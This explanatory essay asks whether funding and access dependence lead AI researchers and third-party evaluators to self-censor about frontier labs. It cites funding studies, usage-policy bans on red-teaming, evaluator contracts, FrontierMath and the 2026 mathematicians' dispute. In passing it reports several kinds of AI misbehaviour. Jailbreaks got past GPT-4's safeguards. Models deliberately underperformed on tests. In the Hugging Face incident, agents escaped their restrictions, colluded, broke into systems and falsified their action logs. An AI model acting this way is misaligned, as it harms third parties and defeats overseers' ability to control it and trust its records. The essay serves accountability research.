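Trišović and Sivaloganathan compared funders by how researchers used AI models, not by research topic. Among papers with no identified funder, 13.3% modified or built on a model. Papers with only private funding were 6.3 percentage points more likely to do so, and those with only public funding were 4.7 points more likely. Public funding was associated with more use of models that anyone can download, but private funding was not. The differences are real but small, since funding source explained less than one percentage point of the variation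 in how researchers used models.

Researchers can also depend on a company's products without taking its money. Aitken and colleagues read 100 papers from the 2022 edition of EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, and found that 87 used a pre-trained model, nearly always one made by a company. Companies had also contributed to most of the 2022 models, datasets and previous best results that the papers relied on, although only 13.3% of papers published that year in the field's main archive had a company author.

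That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because 44 of the 100 papers in the sample themselves had a company author, and researchers tend to build on work from leading conferences. Aitken and colleagues say their results do not prove "corporate capture", in which companies use their influence to steer research. They measured dependence, which may limit the questions that researchers can practically ask.

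Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few companies, not from scientific breakthroughs. These companies could therefore, in her view, influence both the direction of AI and the universities that wanted to study it. She compared them to the US military during the Cold War, which she said had shaped academic research and punished dissenters, and thought they were trying to silence and sideline critics in much the same way.

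Her historical parallel makes it plausible that companies influence which topics academics study, but academics are less dependent on companies in one respect than her argument implies. Even among the latest papers that Trišović and Sivaloganathan examined, about 92% of those that used or built on a model used one that anyone could download. Companies made many of these models, but they can't take back a copy that a researcher has already downloaded.

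### Why people compare AI with drugs and tobacco

Medicine offers the best evidence that funding and conclusions go together. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have spent 25 years collecting trials of similar treatments, dividing them by funder, and comparing the results. They can do this because most trial reports name their funder and trials in one area are often similar enough to combine.

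In 2017 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 75 comparisons of company-funded and other studies, covering more than 8,000 trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, reports that the company-funded studies were 1.34 times as likely as the others to reach a favourable conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured a treatment, about 67 out of 100 company-funded trials would.

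Not every review finds a statistically significant effect. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery trials, found positive main results in 46.9% of company-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that was not significant. But the ratio is 1.26, well inside Cochrane's range, so the review may have had too few trials to detect the effect. Some of the effect may also not reflect bias, because companies have good reason to fund trials of treatments they already expect to work.

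Tobacco is a useful comparison because there is evidence that the industry intended to influence research. Its research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, leading to nearly 2,600 papers. Documents from litigation showed that lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous and looked for research that attributed lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

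The Abdallas have no such documents for technology companies and don't claim that the companies mean to distort research. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, because most people think technology has done more good than harm and because its harms are harder to trace than a death from smoking. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, after early readers insisted that peer review, which medicine also has, would protect AI research.

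Money could influence AI research in some of the ways it influences medicine. Hagendorff and Meding cite research on doctors who wrongly believed that small gifts didn't affect them. If the same is true of a professor with a company grant, she could reach a conclusion friendlier to the company and sincerely believe it.

Researchers can also reach a different conclusion by choosing a different statistical standard. Meta's researchers once counted a benefit to users' well-being as significant if the result had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance when there was no real effect. Researchers who collaborated with Meta on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard for possible harms. They found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The probability of such a result arising by chance was 1.5% before they corrected for having tested many outcomes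 and 7.6% afterwards, and they reported no significant effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the result would have been significant by the standard Meta had applied to well-being.

Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the election team did nothing wrong by doing it. Critics picked this one pair of studies because it illustrates their point, so it can't show how often standards differ.

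The effect of company money in medicine is probably not a good guide to its size in AI. Drug trials test whether a product works, so a reader can tell which result the company would prefer. A typical AI paper proposes a method and claims that it beats the previous best, and Aitken and colleagues counted 73 such claims in their 100 papers. Google has no preferred result for most of these claims. AI research of this kind is closer to laboratory science than to clinical trials, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how company money affects laboratory research.

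Comparing company-funded papers with others is more useful when the papers evaluate a company's product, for example by testing how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. To detect a difference as large as the one Cochrane found, with 67% of company-funded papers and 50% of the others reaching a favourable verdict, researchers would need about 130 papers of each kind. If companies fund one paper in ten, researchers would have to find around 1,300 papers on closely related questions. Few questions in AI have attracted that many, and models change so fast that a paper from 2024 and one from 2026 may not test the same thing.

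Google has made the same inference about other people's funding, dismissing critical research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, had paid for it.

### Does anyone hold back?

None of these studies measures whether academics withhold criticism. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, gives the clearest argument that they have reason to. Companies influence who gets grants, both directly and because public funders increasingly expect applicants to have a company partner. They offer internships and jobs to PhD students, and their employees review papers and run conference committees. A professor who annoys one company could therefore lose a grant, harm her students' prospects, and worry that the company's employees are reviewing her next paper.

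Kirkham thinks company money has a "chilling effect" on speech but offers no data. The argument is stronger for renewable grants than for one-off awards, because each renewal gives the company a chance to refuse without giving a reason.

The documented case again comes from the tobacco industry. After law students at the University of Toronto helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, Imperial Tobacco withdrew its usual funding from the law faculty's annual conference. There seems to be no public record of a frontier lab punishing a university this way, but as with job applicants, the lack of a record is only weak reassurance.

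The Abdallas suggest that the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, may be an example of caution. Companies provided about a third of its money, and the Abdallas say it stayed largely quiet about ethical problems its funders caused, although it employed some of the best-known researchers on fairness. They accept that the funding may not be the reason. A research institute may not usually comment on companies at all.

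Some writers make the stronger claim that companies bind academics by contract. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research*, says that companies require university collaborators to sign non-disclosure agreements, but she cites no agreement and names nobody who signed one. Such contracts may well exist, but until someone produces one for an AI grant, there is no basis for saying how common they are or what they forbid. At least one company has publicly promised academics more freedom than this. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress that Facebook would have no prior control over what a group of independent academics published about social media and elections.

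### What the money makes possible

Even Kirkham, who wants universities to stop rewarding academics for winning company money, accepts that it pays for research that would not otherwise exist. Some experiments need a company's cooperation, and students gain from internships. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding published more and that the funding let them pursue more novel and interesting topics.

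Hagendorff and Meding also checked whether companies neglect the social consequences of AI. They found that company papers at the three conferences used terms related to social impact about as often as academic papers did. A paper can mention social impact without criticising anyone, but the result doesn't fit the idea that company money drives the subject out of research.

Academics can also succeed without company money. The Abdallas could establish the funding of 149 professors at four of the world's top computer science departments, and 72 of them had no company grant on record. About nine in ten papers at the conferences that Gnewuch and Ruas studied had no recorded company funding. These figures don't show how many academics turned the money down and how many were never offered it, and no study seems to have followed people who refused.

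Refusing company money may be harder for someone without tenure. Kirkham points out that universities often judge academics by the grant money they bring in and sometimes set targets for it. When some colleagues win company grants, the targets rise for everyone, including people who would rather not apply. A young lecturer who refuses a lab's money could then lose out at her university, even if the lab doesn't know who she is.

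## Can researchers who need a lab's models publish against it?

A researcher who refuses a lab's money may still need its models, because studying how ChatGPT answers people requires using ChatGPT. Academics in this position regularly publish unflattering findings about the labs. The companies' rules mainly restrict one method, deliberately provoking a model into misbehaving. In early 2024 the leading companies' terms forbade most such testing, and some researchers who did it anyway lost their accounts. Nobody seems to have measured how many others decided not to try.

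### Who decides who gets access

For the ordinary paid service, a company makes no judgement about the researcher and takes an interest only if the account breaks its rules.

Researcher programmes, which offer free credits or deeper access to a model, are different because company staff choose who gets in. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest outside account of them. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Its 23 authors, most of them at American universities, include people who test AI systems and people who study the law on testing. They found that OpenAI ran a researcher programme, Anthropic offered limited early access, and Google had neither. Applicants often heard nothing when they were turned down, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. The paper suggests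 that some of this may be due to a backlog of applications and few staff to read them.

A critic who hears nothing therefore can't tell whether the company has a backlog or is holding a grudge, just as a rejected job applicant can't. Longpre and colleagues also worry that companies favour researchers who share their values. If they do, papers from these programmes will be friendlier to the companies than average.

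AI companies donate some credits to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American public programme, which chooses the researchers who receive them. For unreleased models there is usually no application process, and the company invites whom it likes. This matters most to the evaluators who test models before release, but in autumn 2026 mathematicians also complained about it.

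### What the terms forbid

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Breaking the policy breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or sue. According to Longpre and colleagues, the policies of early 2024 banned jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and requests for hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. Anthropic's policy also banned "adversarial testing". The companies wrote these bans to stop malicious users but made no clear exception for someone who asks for hate speech to measure how easily the model produces it. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask what exemption they had and got no reply.

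Some companies promised not to take legal action against people who reported security flaws. These promises covered traditional security problems, such as getting into somebody else's account. Anthropic and Meta also kept the right to decide who qualified, reserving in their policies "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith".

Longpre and colleagues recorded the position of four frontier labs in early 2024:

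| Lab | Access for researchers | Promise not to penalise testing | Appeal against a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Researcher programme | Security research, plus academic safety research from January 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Limited early access | Security research only, at the company's discretion | None found |
| Google | None found | None found | None found |
| Meta | Downloadable models | Security research only, at the company's discretion | None found |

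The table shows the terms researchers faced when they first complained, and the companies may have changed them since.

These rules don't cover opinions. A professor who writes that Anthropic is reckless hasn't broken its usage policy. A doctor who asks a chatbot 500 ordinary medical questions and reports that 25 answers were dangerous probably hasn't either. But a researcher who asks the same chatbot for help with a weapon, to see whether it refuses, has broken the policy even if she deletes the answer. Studies like hers show whether a lab's safeguards work, so the rules most restrict the evidence that would embarrass a lab most. If she drops the study because the terms forbid it, that isn't self-censorship, because a contract stopped her.

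### Accounts that companies closed

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, and that Midjourney did so most often. They withhold nearly all the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Without dates, numbers or explanations from the companies, readers can't judge whether any company was punishing criticism. OpenAI used both automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its policy. An automated filter can flag a banned prompt regardless of who typed it or why, but researchers lose access to their accounts whether or not the company meant to punish them.

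The paper describes one case, involving the artist Reid Southen, who is also one of its authors. He and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests, without warning or justification. Each suspension cost money because the company gave no refunds. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. It then rewrote its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over this kind of research. One clause warned users who knowingly infringed copyright at the company's expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

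Midjourney makes image generators rather than general models, so it isn't a frontier lab, and its behaviour may not be typical of OpenAI or Anthropic. Southen also later published the finding and an account of the suspensions under his own name.

A later paper, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), adds that developers have targeted AI researchers for their work and have told some to redact parts of it. It relies on one earlier source for this and names neither the researchers nor the developers. Some redactions are reasonable, such as withholding instructions for an attack until the company has fixed the flaw, but the paper gives too little detail to tell whether these were of that kind. Following such an instruction also isn't self-censorship.

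The better evidence of self-censorship comes from informal discussions Longpre et al. had with colleagues. Some researchers waited for someone else to try a test first, then copied whatever went unpunished. Others chose milder subjects, such as a model's text rather than its images, which can be more shocking. Some who found a flaw told only close contacts, because they didn't know how much they could safely publish.

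The paper doesn't give the number of people who described each habit, and it describes its evidence as "an imperfect sample". The sample includes only people who had chosen to do safety research, so it misses anyone the rules had put off entirely, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. The paper also argues for a change in company policy, which might make the problem look larger.

Even so, the same paper cites about 20 outside studies of weaknesses in released models. In one, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by using languages with little training data. In another, GPT-4 gave instructions for making weapons and narcotics. Both teams needed OpenAI's model, probably broke its rules and published anyway. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly.

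### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules. One would protect them from lawsuits and the other from suspensions.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue a researcher who tested its model in good faith. A company could otherwise sue under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who get round technical locks. Companies had already used the first law against security researchers. The paper's nearest example from the AI industry is OpenAI's response when the New York Times sued it for copyright infringement. OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. That was a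 dispute between two companies, but an academic could easily imagine a lab making the same argument in a letter to her.

The technical safe harbour covers account suspensions, which are a much more likely punishment than a lawsuit. Under it, companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, review suspensions openly and restore accounts closed by mistake. They would also promise not to limit research because it went against their interests.

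An invented example shows why quick appeals could matter more than the legal promise. A doctoral student runs three projects on one company's model. One is a jailbreak study, worth $5,000 to her. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the study will lose her the account, which would also ruin the other two projects, worth $60,000 to her. Her expected loss is $6,000, so she drops the study. Suppose the company promised to decide appeals within 30 days and restore genuine researchers' accounts. A suspension would then delay her work by a month, a loss of perhaps $5,000. Even with the chance of suspension still at 10%, her expected loss would fall to $500, and she would go ahead.

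Criminals could call themselves researchers, so Longpre and colleagues would base the protection on what people do rather than who they say they are. Anyone who harmed users or published an attack too early would lose it. Researchers could also register their plans in advance, so that the company could check a flagged account against a list. Universities or non-profits could vouch for their own staff and take responsibility for misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role as the intermediary through which outsiders could study Meta's social media data.

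The proposal would not remove the companies' influence altogether. Longpre and colleagues concede that a company might accept only a few partners and leave out the more critical ones. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law, and some AI-generated images are illegal to produce for any purpose. And the proposal asks researchers to stay quiet after reporting a flaw, usually for 90 days. A fixed delay threatens criticism much less than a company's veto does, because the researcher knows from the start that she will be free to publish.

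In January 2024, after seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the researchers thought it was still unclear which activities this protected. Cohere, a smaller developer, already allowed deliberate attacks on its models if the tester reported the results immediately.

Progress after that seems to have been slow. In October 2024 researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held a workshop with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, where many speakers again called for legal and technical protection. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January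 2026) still urged governments to create safe harbours against lawsuits and suspensions. It added that companies could promise in a contract not to retaliate, without waiting for a law.

At the workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of research stopped by fear would greatly help the case for legal protection. This suggests that campaigners had few cases they could cite in public. Such cases may be rare, or the people involved may prefer not to be named, like the researchers whose suspensions Longpre and colleagues kept anonymous.

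### What the Coalition's survey measured

The newest figures come from *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's survey of its own members, published on 27 October 2026. Among the independent AI researchers who took part, 72% named "Lack of Transparency from AI Developers" as a major barrier to their work. Of those surveyed, 55% said the environment for their personal safety was getting worse.

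The 72% describes a lack of access rather than self-censorship, because a researcher who can't find out how a company filters its model's answers has no finding to withhold. According to the announcement, even governments that use AI systems often don't know that the parts where decisions are made are closed to them.

The announcement doesn't mention any question about fear of losing model access or funds. It says money is the pressure researchers face most consistently, but attributes this mainly to US government cuts, along with charitable funders who are nervous of the Trump administration or close to Silicon Valley. It also says large AI labs have sent small non-profits aggressive subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony). These could well frighten people into silence, but the announcement doesn't name any lab or recipient, or say whether anyone stopped publishing as a result.

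The Coalition's members also don't take money from big technology companies, so the survey leaves out many of the people most likely to be holding back, such as professors with Google grants. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. If 50 researchers answered, 72% would be 36 people, and the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points even for a random sample of members.

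### The mathematicians' dispute

In September 2026 some mathematicians who had rarely had reason to think about AI companies' terms found that they needed the companies' models. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI had not released the model, so other mathematicians couldn't use it.

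The same week, Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit a collaborator, Levent Alpöge, because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster wrote that he wished he did not have to be concerned with this part of the story, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. He had done some of his work with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and worried that the company had seen that work. According to a Guardian editorial, OpenAI denied directly accessing the material but could not rule out that data from his use of its products "helped improve our model".

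Buckmaster's account of the pressure is an unproven accusation. If it is right, a lab tried to influence what an outsider said about a rival, but he still credited Alpöge and then described the pressure in public.

Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the companies' conduct. Tao (2026) reproduces it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, who include Terence Tao, argue that companies use famous problems as a benchmark and rush out solutions without explaining the ideas or citing earlier work properly. The declaration names no company, perhaps out of caution, though the signatories may also have wanted to address the whole industry.

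Few academics have less to fear than a Fields medallist, so the declaration is what we would expect from the reasoning about self-censorship. It shows that researchers in a field can criticise the labs loudly while wanting access to their best tools, but not that junior mathematicians feel equally free to do so.

Inc. Russia, a business news site, says that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology that week after researchers there criticised it. If OpenAI was punishing its critics, this would be the nearest known parallel to Imperial Tobacco's treatment of the Toronto law faculty. But the report is brief and doesn't give the company's reason, and OpenAI may have withdrawn because the critics didn't want its money.

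The dispute turned to access in October. On the 6th, OpenAI released solutions to 377 hard problems, by the count in Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), again from models that the public can't use. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about the release. The Institute nevertheless said that it did not endorse using the field's hardest problems to test proprietary models that other mathematicians can't use, according to a Guardian report relayed by Infobae.

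On 15 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million to a $15 million initiative at the Simons Foundation, a large funder of mathematical research, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians*. Anthropic's share includes cash, computing power and access to its model Claude. Researchers whom the foundation supports will also get both companies' tools. The foundation will manage and award the funding, partly through an open call for proposals, so a mathematician who has criticised OpenAI doesn't have to apply to OpenAI. This arrangement resembles what Longpre and colleagues wanted from universities and non-profits. But the companies still decide which models to supply and whether to give again.

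Mathematicians still raised objections when they met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, two weeks after the gift. Infobae relays The Observer's account of the meeting, which three Fields medallists attended. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Navier–Stokes prize, asked why companies should decide who may use these tools, and by what criteria. He compared them with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides on access. He accepted that some secrets are legitimate, such as a method for breaking the encryption that protects online shopping, but objected to private ownership of fundamental knowledge. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said that no institution in her native Romania could apply to use the models, and that most countries were in the same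 position.

Tao had told The Observer a few weeks earlier that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up solutions that its models have found. He objected that the company then chooses who writes the paper. An author Anthropic has picked and paid has some reason not to write that the result is less important than the company thinks. No example of this is publicly known, and other mathematicians can criticise the paper once it appears.

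Tao also warned, in a comment quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), that incentives for mathematicians might now favour "no longer sharing any promising research directions". This would be a kind of self-censorship, but they would be doing it to stop a company from reaching results first, and it wouldn't protect the company from criticism.

### Working without favours

Some critical research requires only an ordinary subscription. An academic can use one to measure how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, treats men and women differently, or invents references, and the company sees the results when everyone else does.

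Researchers can also download open models and run them on their own machines, where no company can close their account. Longpre and colleagues say this is one reason so much outside testing used Meta's Llama models. Researchers can also see more of a downloaded model than of a closed one, and it doesn't change halfway through an experiment. But the licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property. That could matter to an artist suing Meta but would rarely affect an academic.

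Open models are good enough for many questions about how AI systems fail, even when they lag behind the best closed ones. Last year's open model will often do for testing whether a type of jailbreak works in principle. But a researcher who wants to know whether it also works on the version of ChatGPT that millions of people use needs an OpenAI account, and again faces the risk of depending on the company she is studying. The lag is more serious in mathematics. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told The Observer that open models are no substitute because they can't compete with the most advanced ones.

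Paying customers can't study everything either. When ChatGPT refuses a request, they can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter, which matters for studying how robust the safeguards are. They can't examine the model as it was before safety training. And Buckmaster couldn't find out for himself whether his work in Codex had helped to train OpenAI's model.

Outsiders can study an unreleased model only through what the company publishes, but that can be enough to find mistakes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the computer-checked version of the proof and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the computer-checked version is probably a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

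But published successes don't reveal how often a model fails. If OpenAI's model solved 377 problems in 500 attempts, its success rate is about 75%, but if it took 10,000 attempts, the rate is less than 4%. Only the company knows how many attempts the model made. Sometimes outsiders can't check a claimed success either. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until they do, even experts who need nothing from OpenAI can't check it for errors.

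## How freely can outside evaluators report what they find?

Third-party evaluators see things that other outsiders can't, including unreleased models and sometimes a lab's internal records. They have published findings that embarrassed labs, but the lab has usually read the text first and had the right to remove confidential information.

An evaluator might say less than it knows because a contract forbids it, because it fears the lab won't invite it back, or because it has grown close to the lab's staff. Contracts are the best documented, since OpenAI has published parts of its contracts. The best evidence for fear of not being invited back is one frank footnote. No public case seems to show that closeness changed a finding.

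### What evaluators can see

In a typical test before release, the lab gives the evaluator remote access to an early version of the model. The evaluator runs its own tests for days or weeks and sends the lab a draft report. The lab checks the draft and publishes a summary in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. The evaluator may then publish a longer report.

Evaluators had much less freedom in early 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. It couldn't train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, and it never saw the final version, which was better in some ways that mattered for the test. If METR had found something alarming and OpenAI had ignored it, METR could have warned the public only by breaking its agreement.

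METR later said that nobody should think of this work as an audit. Some people in AI safety had come to believe that METR officially oversaw the labs and would publicly warn of any serious problem it found, so they could mistake its silence for good news.

Access has improved since then. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the organisations that tested GPT-5 were given early versions of the model, and those studying biological and cyber risks also received versions without the safeguards. Several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI offers every evaluator money or credits, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

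The model runs on the lab's computers, so the lab may be able to see every question an evaluator asks and could train later models to do well on them. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether they kept records of these questions, one said it would check with the evaluators first. Another offered to keep no data if an evaluator asked and it was technically feasible.

### What the contracts allow

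OpenAI says it reviews and approves evaluators' publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy". It lists METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on an earlier model, o1, among those published after such a review.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published alongside this description give the company wider powers. One requires the evaluator to get written approval before any publication and doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing, though other parts of the contract may. The evaluator must also keep the terms of the agreement confidential, so it might need permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the text.

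Under another, less restrictive excerpt, researchers can publish results from the publicly released version of an OpenAI model, and most other information stops being confidential after two years.

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model in March and finds that it lies about its work in 8% of tasks. OpenAI releases the model in May, and the evaluator repeats the tests on the public version and finds 3%. Under the generous excerpt, it can publish the 3% freely but needs approval to publish the 8%, and therefore to tell anyone that the rate fell. Readers would want to know about the fall, because either OpenAI fixed the problem or the model got better at hiding it.

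OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and doesn't say which evaluators signed which terms. There is no public example of the company refusing to approve a report because the findings were unfavourable, but an evaluator in that position might not be allowed to say so.

### FrontierMath and the unnamed funder

A confidentiality clause can mislead people even if it doesn't affect the results. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original, very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned and paid for it, but the announcement didn't mention this. On 20 December OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

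In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that mathematicians had written problems for FrontierMath without knowing who was paying. Epoch had told some of them that a lab was funding the work, but not which one. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

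He also disclosed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Later that month Epoch said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to another 50 so it could test OpenAI's models independently.

Epoch kept silent because of a contract it had chosen to sign. Its silence did some harm, because mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI didn't get the chance, and readers of the FrontierMath announcement didn't know that one of the companies the benchmark would rank had paid for it.

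But the contract didn't stop Epoch from publishing an unwelcome score. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, so the gap didn't prove that the original claim was false.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Evaluators have rarely written about anything as embarrassing for a lab as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on thousands of AI agents, systems that work on a task by themselves for hours or days, when some of them escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, to investigate.

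Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the other, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The question is reasonable, but a yes would also be convenient for OpenAI, because it would attribute part of the problem to an unusual test.

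OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The evaluators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they told the company that their data was incomplete, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI selected. On the last visit they received almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to analyse the data.

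The evaluators couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had made unavailable even to its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Longer access and more staff would have reduced this problem, which has nothing to do with censorship.

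Even so, the published findings were bad for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all those the investigators noticed were small tests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own, published the same day, was 37. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside work informed its analysis, but the investigators hadn't seen that report before publication and didn't check its claims.

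### What OpenAI could change in the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them quote only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some details of how the main model was trained and used.

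The investigators protected themselves by putting a statement about redactions on the first page. They and OpenAI agreed on how to describe most of the cuts. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it, they could have changed the statement to say so. According to the published statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. Readers can therefore learn whether the investigators think the missing material matters, though they can't see it themselves.

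OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality. In response, Wijk and colleagues made corrections, along with edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They don't list these edits, so readers can't tell whether they softened harsh sentences or only clarified confusing ones.

In a footnote, the investigators write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They say they still stand by their substantive claims.

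This is probably the closest thing to a first-hand public admission of self-censorship by people who depend on a frontier lab, but it's unclear from the footnote whether they left out an opinion or only softened it. Writing the footnote also counts in their favour, since readers can allow for the pressure.

The motive they describe includes concern for the public as well as self-interest. Suppose a blunter paragraph would be worth $100,000 to the public, and the evaluators expect to do four more investigations worth $1 million each. If the blunter wording raised the chance of losing all four by more than 2.5 percentage points, even someone who cared only about the public would soften it. These evaluators would be giving up a little public benefit now to secure more later, whereas the doctoral student who deleted her post was protecting her own career at the public's expense.

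This reasoning would justify restraint in every report. Evaluators who always expect another investigation always have a reason to be gentle, so readers never get the blunt report that the restraint was supposed to make possible. The estimate of 2.5 points is also a guess about what a company will tolerate, and a lab gains if evaluators guess too high.

In this case OpenAI doesn't seem to have punished the evaluators. It invited them back after each of their first two drafts, gave them more data each time, and signed a new agreement with METR in November. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed only OpenAI for what they called extremely restrictive terms, and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash.

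### More unwelcome findings

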